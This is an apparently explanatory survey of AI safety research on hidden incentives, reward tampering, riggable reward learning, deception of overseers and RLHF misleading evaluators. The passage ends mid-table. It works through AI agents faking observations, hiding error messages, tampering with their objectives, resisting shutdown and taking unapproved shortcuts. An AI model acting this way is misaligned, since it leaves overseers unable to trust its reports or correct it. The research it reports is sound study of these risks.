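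Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of competition in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by learning what its users like, but also by changing what they like or driving away users who are hard to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift exists whenever the shift would raise the score. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

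In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers trained the learner with myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its immediate score, so it should defect. With ordinary training, it nearly always did.

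Then they added population-based training, without changing the game or its scoring. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating. Learners that had cooperated earlier were now collecting the benefits, so they scored well and were copied. Population-based training had the same effect in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict next time.

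Removing the competition did not always solve the problem. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it also counted only the immediate score. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated earlier, and it wrongly credited that reward to the current move.

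Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service in which showing an article makes users more interested in its topic and affects whether they come back. The recommender was a one-layer neural network, so it probably wasn't planning anything. It became accurate sooner with population-based training than with ordinary training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, so the relevant result is the difference between training methods. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, and caused less below that level.

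One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner rarely benefits from the changes it caused. This brought behavior in the simple tests close to normal but didn't work well in the news service. A developer who makes an algorithm myopic therefore can't assume that the incentive will stay hidden.

### Preferences that the system can change

A recommender can change the preferences people use to judge it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical user, Bob, whose recommender can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. If the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the total is zero after two exposures and positive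 from the third. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences. If the best average score after changing someone's preferences is higher than the best without changing them, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them.

Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that ignores later effects is the most likely to promote it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

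Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him from conversion, but the same rule would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either permitted influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as leaving them alone. In Bob's case, the only such policy is to do nothing. These examples are small and constructed, but they show that none of the eight objectives is both safe and useful in every setting.

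Algorithms have also discovered this sort of influence in simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, traced the incentive in a causal influence diagram, a graph of what can affect what, and then trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated readers of political news. It consistently learned to polarise them early, so that its later recommendations would succeed more often. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found that a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and that a myopic recommender did so to a lesser degree. On their measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than one with a penalty for shifting preferences.

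In both studies, the researchers chose the rules by which users' preferences changed. The results are good evidence that learning algorithms will exploit such rules if they exist, but they don't establish how closely real people follow them. Direct evidence shows that the content people see can affect their behaviour, mood and beliefs, and the 2024 paper lists clickbait as a documented harm. It is much harder to establish that a platform changes people's preferences *because* doing so raises its score. According to the 2022 paper, nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Carroll, commenting on a forum as micahcarroll, distinguishes influence that a score rewards from influence that is only a side effect, and says that most recommenders look for the one item a user is most likely to engage with right now. He also rejects the common claim that recommenders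 must make people more predictable, because a system could score just as well with users whose tastes keep changing if they enjoy nearly everything it offers.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to score a forecast only when it can't influence anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer kind of AI. After the oracle answers, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Only unread answers can raise its score, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. An oracle forecasting bank runs would report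 the chance of a run if no forecast were published, and would gain nothing by frightening depositors.

One test of the design used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For example, it predicted a profit of 6 for one company, which was correct if nobody read the prediction, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

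This gap is harmless when people ask for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. For other questions, the gap can make an answer useless. Armstrong ran a competition for good questions to ask such an oracle, and conceded in *Contest* that the oracle's answer might be about "another world, that we don't inhabit".

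The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can score against real outcomes. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors sometimes try the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. The overseer can't ask a second oracle the same question in those cases, because the first would then do best by predicting what happens when people react to the second one's answer. The same problem arises if two firms run their own oracles without coordinating. Each firm's hidden forecasts would be about a world where people have read the other firm's published ones, so the two oracles could gradually learn to support each other's self-fulfilling predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that safety depends on how the model represents the imagined world internally, which the scoring formula doesn't determine.

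Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed limiting the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This makes it harder for the oracle to persuade someone to release it, but even if it can only answer "run" or "no run", answering "run" can still start a run.

### Scoring forecasts that people do read

If people will act on a forecast, the alternative is to change the scoring rule. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that remove the incentive to manipulate in one model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as the designer likes, given a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome. But these rules penalise errors of the same size very differently depending on the forecast. Suppose that raising the forecast by one percentage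 point can raise the true chance by up to one point, and the designer wants errors below one point. Their rule then penalises a small error near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. They proved that any rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar problem, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Even when a scoring rule ensures accuracy, the forecaster still prefers some accurate forecasts to others. Under the paper's rule, it would choose either the lowest or the highest, which in the opening example means 5% or 95%. A designer could make the rule favour the lower forecast, but would first have to decide which outcome is better.

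Oesterheld and colleagues also considered training methods, such as ordinary retraining, that adjust the forecast while treating the outcome as fixed. Under suitable conditions, retraining leads to an accurate forecast. If more than one forecast would be accurate, retraining doesn't optimize for any particular one, and the starting forecast determines which one it reaches. With the reaction in the table, retraining ends at 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and at 90% from any above 60%.

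Boeken and colleagues later proposed scoring the gap between the forecast and the probability it brings about. For a yes-or-no event, one estimate of the squared gap is (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂), where *p* is the forecast and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two independent outcomes that follow it. The average is zero for 5%, 50% and 95% alike, so the forecaster no longer gains by making events predictable. But one outcome isn't enough to estimate the gap. A lender that gives the same rating to thousands of similar applicants can observe many outcomes, whereas a particular bank run happens once or not at all.

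A forecaster can also make a separate prediction for each possible response. In the Covid example, it could say that a surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements would be correct whatever officials did. Boeken and colleagues proved that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Ordinary scoring rules still fail to elicit it, because the forecast influences which response people choose, and therefore which prediction can be checked.

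Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker picks B, so nobody tests the claim about A, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

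Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and scoring each on how much better it does than the others. If one steers the decision towards an easier prediction, its rivals find the prediction easier too, so it gains nothing. Hudson proved that in equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option, and that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this without building in a preference for particular outcomes. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but worse about actions in general, and the benefit to the decision-maker stopped growing. Competitive scoring avoided these problems and removed manipulation from models that had already learned it.

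The proofs assume that the forecasters share the same information, and nobody had tried the method outside a toy environment when Hudson published it. The method also needs a decision-maker whose options cover the ways a forecast could affect the outcome. A central bank could ask forecasters for the chance of a bank run with and without a deposit guarantee, but thousands of depositors would still read the published answers and decide whether to withdraw.

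## When does an agent gain by changing its instructions or its overseer's beliefs?

An agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing can affect its score. In a system with many parts, designers can easily miss a way that an action affects the score. Causal influence diagrams help them find these paths. They combine causal graphs with influence diagrams, which analysts traditionally used to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the combined diagrams to predict what a system trained to maximise a score has an incentive to do.

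In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its scores and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow from A to B means A can affect B. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and shows information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. For example, *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) includes a diagram of a coding agent that receives a script, decides whether to run it, and counts as helpful if the script runs correctly.

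An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its score. Therefore, however capable the agent is, influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if the diagram has a path that follows the arrows forwards from a decision, through X, to a score.

Although a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent, it can't show that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. A designer might draw an arrow from the overseer's mood to the grade even if this overseer grades the same way in any mood. *Agent Incentives* proves that whenever a path through X exists, the agent would have a reason to influence X under some set of numbers that fits the diagram, though it may have none under others.

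### Two routes to the same grade

In the ledger example, the agent can affect its grade by two routes:

- **Intended:** action → state of the ledger → evidence → overseer's belief → grade
- **Unintended:** action → evidence → overseer's belief → grade

Both routes pass through the overseer's belief. The path rule flags the belief of any overseer whose opinion determines the score, even if the agent is honest, because an honest repair also earns its score by changing what the overseer believes. The unintended route is a problem because it bypasses the ledger. The overseer could block this route by ignoring the report and choosing which entries to inspect, but would then lose any help an honest report could give.

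*Agent Incentives* also gives an exact test for cases where the numbers are known. In the test, the agent takes its best action, but one variable, X, is set to the value it would have had under some other action, *d*. The best action's other effects stay the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if this change alters its expected score. In symbols, E[*U*(X_*d*)] ≠ E[*U*] must hold for every optimal policy, where *U* is the score and X_*d* is the value of X under *d*.

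The ledger agent's best action is to repair three errors and write the steering report, which nets 18.5. Suppose the overseer instead believed what a neutral report would have led them to believe. If the three repaired errors were among the 12 noticeable ones, the overseer would notice the other nine and award a grade of 11, and the agent would net 9.5. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's belief, worth 9 points. If a program graded the ledger by counting the errors directly, changing the overseer's belief would make no difference to the grade, so the agent would have no such incentive. The report might still confuse the overseer, but only as a side effect, which the definition excludes.

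The 9 points come from the numbers in the example. A diagram alone doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows what affects what. An agent may also fail to act on an incentive that its score contains. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, and points out that an incentive has no effect on behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

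In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how often language models take such opportunities. They gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to cover a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without the required approval. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it about 8% of the time if it helped with the task and 0.5% if it didn't. When the rules forbade it, blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took a shortcut.

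Whether a shortcut was useful clearly affected what the models did, but most models didn't take most of the useful shortcuts. The study is about shortcuts to finishing a task and doesn't establish whether the models had any concept of a score.

### Rocks and diamonds

Reward tampering means getting a high score by interfering with the process that produces the score. It is narrower than reward hacking, which covers any way of getting a high score that the designers would reject if they understood it. An agent that earns points from a glitch in a video game is hacking its reward, and an agent that rewrites the scoreboard is also tampering with it.

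Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two types of reward tampering. An agent can tamper with the function that computes its score, which amounts to changing its instructions, or with the information that the function receives. As an example of the first type, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. The paper's example of the second type is a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

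They illustrate the first type with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its score is

*a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area),

where the settings *a* and *b* are each +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so *a* should be +1 and *b* should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with the settings that reward rocks. Stepping on the user's square, which lies on the agent's direct route, corrects both settings. The agent can also walk around the user, or step on two other squares that flip the settings one at a time.

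Everitt and colleagues work out what three types of agent would do. The scores in the table are for a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond.

| Type of agent | What it does | Score per step at the end | True value per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever score it will receive | Sets both settings to +1 and collects both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Judges the future by its present settings and considers how they may change | Avoids the user and collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
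| Judges the future by its present settings and ignores how they may change | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

A standard agent maximises the scores it will actually receive, so its action can affect the score by changing the settings. Once both settings are +1, every object earns a point.

As a remedy, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that the agent judge future events by its present settings. At time *k*, a standard agent adds up the scores R(*S*_*t*; Θ_*t*), where *S*_*t* is the state of the world at a later time *t* and Θ_*t* is the settings at that time. Schmidhuber's agent adds up R(*S*_*t*; Θ_*k*) instead, so changing the settings later no longer makes a given outcome look better to the agent at time *k*.

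This leaves an indirect path, because new settings would change what the agent does later. An agent that considers such changes can foresee that meeting the user will make it start collecting diamonds, which is a loss under its present settings. It therefore protects its settings, for the same reason Bostrom gave for goal-content integrity. In the simplified grid, the result is worse for the user than outright tampering.

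An agent that ignores such changes plans as though it would follow its present settings forever. Its planning model therefore has no path from the settings to its later actions. The agent sets off to collect the rock, crosses the user's square because that is the direct route, then plans again with the corrected settings. But it doesn't seek correction, so if the user stood slightly off the route, it would have no reason to detour and would collect the rock.

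An agent that ignores changes may also spend a long time pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, have to push them out again. It also does nothing to protect its settings from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the better choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the settings or to let the user change them. The learning algorithm may sometimes determine whether an agent ignores changes. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the settings, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may take them into account.

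The agent that ignores changes provably has no instrumental goal to influence its settings if two assumptions hold. First, the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read the settings, for example, the agent might change them to convince the others that it will cooperate. Second, the score depends on the state of the world and not on the settings in force at the time. Otherwise, the agent could have a direct reason to prefer some settings to others.

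The corresponding claim for the agent that considers changes is that its only possible instrumental goal for its settings is to preserve them. This claim also assumes that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop. If they did, the agent might change them just to see how the user reacted. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems won't fully meet these assumptions.

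### Learning what the user wants

An agent that ignores changes to its objective can't prepare for them. Designers could instead have the agent learn its objective from the user, but if it acts while it learns, it may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. A career in banking is worth 10 and a career in medicine is worth 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose an objective by choosing which parent to ask.

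A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which objective it learns on average. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the learned objective depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid version of the example, in which every step carried a penalty of 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. One agent learned from whichever parent it asked first. The other used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her, whether or not it did.

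| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Score it expects | True value | True value for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

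In the first row, the agent already knows what its mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it, so it wastes 0.4 points on the trip. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor". If it doesn't ask, its objective remains an even mixture of the two careers, which favours taking the money.

The agent in the third row has an even chance of either answer whichever parent it asks, so it isn't rigging anything. It picks the parent who is easier to ask, although that parent is often wrong. An agent can do a lot of harm without rigging, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that its objective will be for its opponent to win. Under either rule, there is a 50% chance that its objective will be a win for white. But losing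 on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

One way to make learning uninfluenceable is to define the score by what the user actually intends. The agent can't observe this intention but treats everything the user says or does as evidence about it. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user wants diamonds. It would learn more from a sincere answer. If it pressured the user into saying "rocks", the answer would give it no evidence, and it would still be 80% sure about diamonds. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as it can, provided it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy.

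In a diagram, the user's answer now affects the score only through the agent's later decisions. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the answer is then to make it more informative. This result needs assumptions similar to the earlier ones. The answers can affect the world only through the agent, can carry information only about the user's intention, and can't enter the score directly. If they entered the score directly, the agent could again gain by changing them.

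Even with these assumptions, an agent that wants more information might get it by interrogating the user forcefully. The agent also depends heavily on its designers to specify how likely each answer is, given what the user wants and what the agent has done. It can't learn this from experience because it never observes the user's intention. If the designers forget to allow for pressure, the agent may take a coerced answer at face value and learn the wrong objective. It could also make the opposite mistake of judging a sincere correction to be uninformative and ignoring it.

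The second agent in the table uses a different method, close to the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of an objective written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever objective someone writes there an hour from now can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the objective that someone *would have* written had nobody turned it on, it learns nothing about that objective by writing its own.

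More generally, designers choose a simple, safe policy, and the agent pursues the objective it would have received if it had followed that policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that following this policy would have led to the correct settings, so it collects diamonds.

Under the three assumptions for the agent that considers changes, the agent's only instrumental goal for its actual settings is to make them more informative about the settings it would have received under the safe policy. The designers don't have to specify how to interpret the user's answers, but the agent must be able to predict how the user would have behaved. It can learn this only if users respond to the same causes in the same way in the real and imagined cases. The method can also fail when the user corrects the agent for something it really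 did, because the agent may disregard a correction that the user would never have made under the safe policy.

These designs make it harder for people to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise where the agent uses an uninfluenceable learning process but ignores the possibility that someone will change it. The agent then has no reason to prevent the change, and the user can replace the process if it causes trouble.

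### Changing what the overseer sees

An agent with the right instructions can still tamper with the evidence. In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and is scored on what it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The highest-scoring plan is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal.

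In this version, the agent and the score function use the same camera. Tampering can therefore hinder the agent, which may need an accurate view to act. If the score function has its own camera, the agent can falsify that camera's view and keep an accurate one for itself. A human overseer usually resembles a score function with its own camera, because the evidence the overseer receives is separate from the information the agent uses.

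One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to compute the score from the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to the lens knows that the diamond is fake, so its score doesn't rise. Everitt and colleagues find that this works if the agent ignores possible changes to its world model and the score function can read the agent's beliefs accurately. The second condition is hard to meet because models can encode the same belief differently. One model might record 90% confidence in a statement as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a score function built for the first would reward the opposite behaviour in the second. The beliefs must also include the relevant facts, which they won't if no observation ever reveals whether the task is complete.

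*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) extended the analysis of incentives to cases where the overseer also makes decisions, using an existing type of multi-agent influence diagram. In its main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or misaligned, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help, and a human then chooses whether to shut it down. Both types of AI gain 10 points if left running and lose 10 if shut down. Helping is worth 1 point to an aligned AI and −1 to a misaligned one, and refusing to help has the opposite values.

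If the human shuts down only AIs that refuse to help, a misaligned AI nets −9 by refusing and 9 by helping. It therefore helps, and the human can't tell aligned and misaligned AIs apart. The human gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each mistake, so they average 0, compared with 1 if they could see the AI's type. This result depends partly on the even odds. If most AIs were misaligned, a human who knew this would have reason to shut down helpful ones too, and helping would no longer reliably protect a misaligned AI.

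Ward and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs. An AI has an incentive to deceive a human about a fact if three conditions hold: it has an incentive to influence the human's decision, it would lose that incentive if the human could observe the fact, and the human would then act differently. This is broader than the usual sense of deception because it includes keeping people from information that the AI itself lacks. Under this definition, an AI has no incentive to deceive an overseer about something the overseer observes directly. Overseers can arrange to observe many facts about an agent's work, but not whether the agent is aligned.

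### Would a large penalty be enough?

A simpler response is to punish agents for misleading their overseers. Suppose an agent gains 5 points if it misleads its overseer undetected, loses 50 if it is caught, and earns 0 if it is honest. If the chance of detection is *p*, misleading has a higher expected score than honesty when 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 50*p*. *Epistemic Traps* gives the break-even chance of detection as the gain divided by the gain plus the penalty, which here is 5/55, or about 9.1%. Honesty would therefore be the better choice for the agent if the overseer caught one deception in ten.

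This works if the agent can't affect the chance of detection. But the overseer imposes the penalty only after coming to believe that the agent was misleading, so the penalty adds another path to the diagram, from the agent's action to the overseer's suspicion to the score. An agent that models its effect on the overseer's beliefs can also choose actions that reduce this suspicion. At a 20% chance of detection, misleading is worth −6 points on average. If the agent can word its report so that the chance falls to 5%, misleading is worth 2.25 points on average, and the agent gains as long as the extra care lowers its score by less than 2.25 points.

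The overseer can respond with a larger penalty. The penalty must exceed 95 points to deter misleading at a 5% chance of detection, and 495 points at a 1% chance. But larger penalties also do more harm when they fall on honest work, which limits how well they deter. Suppose the overseer wrongly punishes 2% of honest work. With a penalty of 50, honesty is then worth −1 on average, and the break-even chance of detection rises from 9.1% to 10.9%. Raising the penalty lowers the break-even point, but never below 2%. An agent that can make its misleading reports look as innocent as honest ones will therefore gain by misleading, whatever the penalty.

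*Epistemic Traps* also reports an experiment on how beliefs about detection affect the choice. Models from six families repeatedly chose between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it failed. Deception has the higher expected score in this game if the chance of failure is below 45%. System prompts gave the models different beliefs about the risk. Models whose prompts made them overconfident chose deception almost every time, even when failure was nearly certain and they could see their recent losses. Models with pessimistic prompts almost never did, even when there was no risk. The results illustrate how little a penalty deters an agent that doesn't expect to incur it, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the models may simply have been following their prompts.

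A penalty can also be too small to offset the gain. Armstrong and colleagues add a 1-point penalty for asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because doing so earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point available from the father's answer.

When designers penalise one way of avoiding correction, an agent may switch to another. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that has to cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down. A button elsewhere on the grid prevents such requests. With no penalty, the agent goes straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designers penalise refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it goes out of its way to trigger them. The designers could also penalise pressing the button, but in a more complicated world they couldn't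 list every way of preventing a request.

Hudson instead proposes giving the agent a way to refuse requests without penalty, and scoring each action as though the agent had refused, with a small bonus for accepting. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points, the detour loses 2, and a shutdown request arrives half the time on the direct route. Under the original objective, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 8. Under the new objective, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses and 10.1 if it accepts, and the detour is worth at most 8.1. The agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one arrives. It receives this score when it chooses the action, so being shut down afterwards doesn't lower the score.

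Hudson proved that the method works for almost any objective that doesn't include preserving itself, and tested it in grid environments. Instructions based on the same idea also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down. The method has some awkward requirements. Developers must give the agent a real ability to refuse correction and rely on the agent not to use it. Every other way of preventing correction must leave the agent at least slightly worse off by its own objective, because the method gives it no reason to avoid one that doesn't.

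## Does training on human judgement reward misleading the judge?

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's opinions of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an overseer picks the output they think is better from each of many pairs. Developers train a grader to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to get high scores from the grader. If the overseer consistently makes the same kind of mistake, the grader learns it, and training rewards the chatbot for exploiting it.

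The standard theory assumes that the overseer chooses noisily but sees everything. If two outputs have true values *G*₁ and *G*₂, the overseer picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(*G*₂ − *G*₁)), so an output worth 1 point more wins 73% of the time. Developers can therefore infer from a 73% win rate that the difference is 1 point. With enough comparisons, they can work out every output's true value, apart from a constant added to all the values, which doesn't affect which output is best.

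In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what this training produces if the overseer sees only part of what happened. This is common, because agents now browse the web and run software in the background. The overseer has to guess what happened from what they saw, and judges the work by the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. Training therefore maximises this judged value instead of the true value.

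### Looking better, and paying to look better

Let *G* be the true value of some course of events and *G*_obs its judged value. The overestimation error is max(0, *G*_obs − *G*), and the underestimation error is max(0, *G* − *G*_obs). A policy's E⁺ and E⁻ are the respective averages of these errors over everything the policy might do.

Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the overseer overrates it more (a higher E⁺) and its judged value is also higher. It shows *overjustification* if the overseer underrates it less (a lower E⁻) but its true value is also lower, so the work has suffered for a better impression. For example, a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week might need 15 minutes to explain last week's work, which leaves time to discuss what to do next. If the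 student spends the whole hour going through that work in detail, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left for that discussion.

The main theorem compares a policy that is best by judged value but not by true value with one that is best by true value but not by judged value. Relative to the second, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests mostly on the fact that a policy's judged value minus its true value equals E⁺ − E⁻. Switching from the second policy to the first raises judged value and lowers true value, so E⁺ − E⁻ must grow. This requires E⁺ to rise, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ to fall, which is overjustification.

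The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the overseer supplies unlimited comparisons. The same problem affects methods that train on preferences without a separate grader. In the ledger example, the steering report is a case of deceptive inflation, because the overseer thinks no errors remain when there are 17. An agent that repairs every error gets an accurate grade.

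### An assistant that hides its error messages

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The overseer sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages to keep a failure out of it. The overseer rates a hidden failure 1 point worse than a visible one. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the overseer suspects a hidden failure with some probability and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried to install CUDA.

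The table gives the values for two settings. In one, CUDA installs half the time and the overseer's suspicion is 50%. In the other, it installs 10% of the time and suspicion is 90%.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Judged value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
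| Tries CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With even odds, the best policy is to try CUDA and leave any errors visible. A visible failure brings the total to −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the overseer thinks the assistant may have stopped instead, so it scores this outcome as 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Training therefore favours hiding errors, even though the overseer knows the assistant might do this and assigns it a 50% probability. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points.

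When installing CUDA rarely works, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver. But a very suspicious overseer estimates the value of stopping at −4.4, because the log would look the same if the assistant had tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. Training instead favours trying to install CUDA and leaving any errors visible, which proves that the assistant isn't hiding anything, even though the attempt fails nine times in ten. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5.

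If a hidden failure is *r* points worse than a visible one, hiding errors looks better than showing them whenever the overseer's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% when *r* = 1. A simulated learner switched between the two behaviours at exactly the threshold given by the formula.

An overseer who knew exactly how the assistant behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would make no error on average. If the assistant always hid its failures, this overseer would treat every log without a CUDA message as a hidden failure. The overseer's estimate of the value of hiding would then fall to its true value of 3.0, and showing errors would be rated higher. So seeing only part of what happens does harm here only because the overseer is wrong about how the assistant behaves, which is hard to avoid while training keeps changing its behaviour.

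### What human evaluators accepted

The theorem describes the policy that looks best to the overseer, but training may not find that policy, and real people may be harder to fool than the overseer in the example. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two graders. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Then 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to consult the passage and decide which answer was right.

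In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could write their own tests and run the code. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a grader, so the researchers first watched how the evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

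Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The last column below covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
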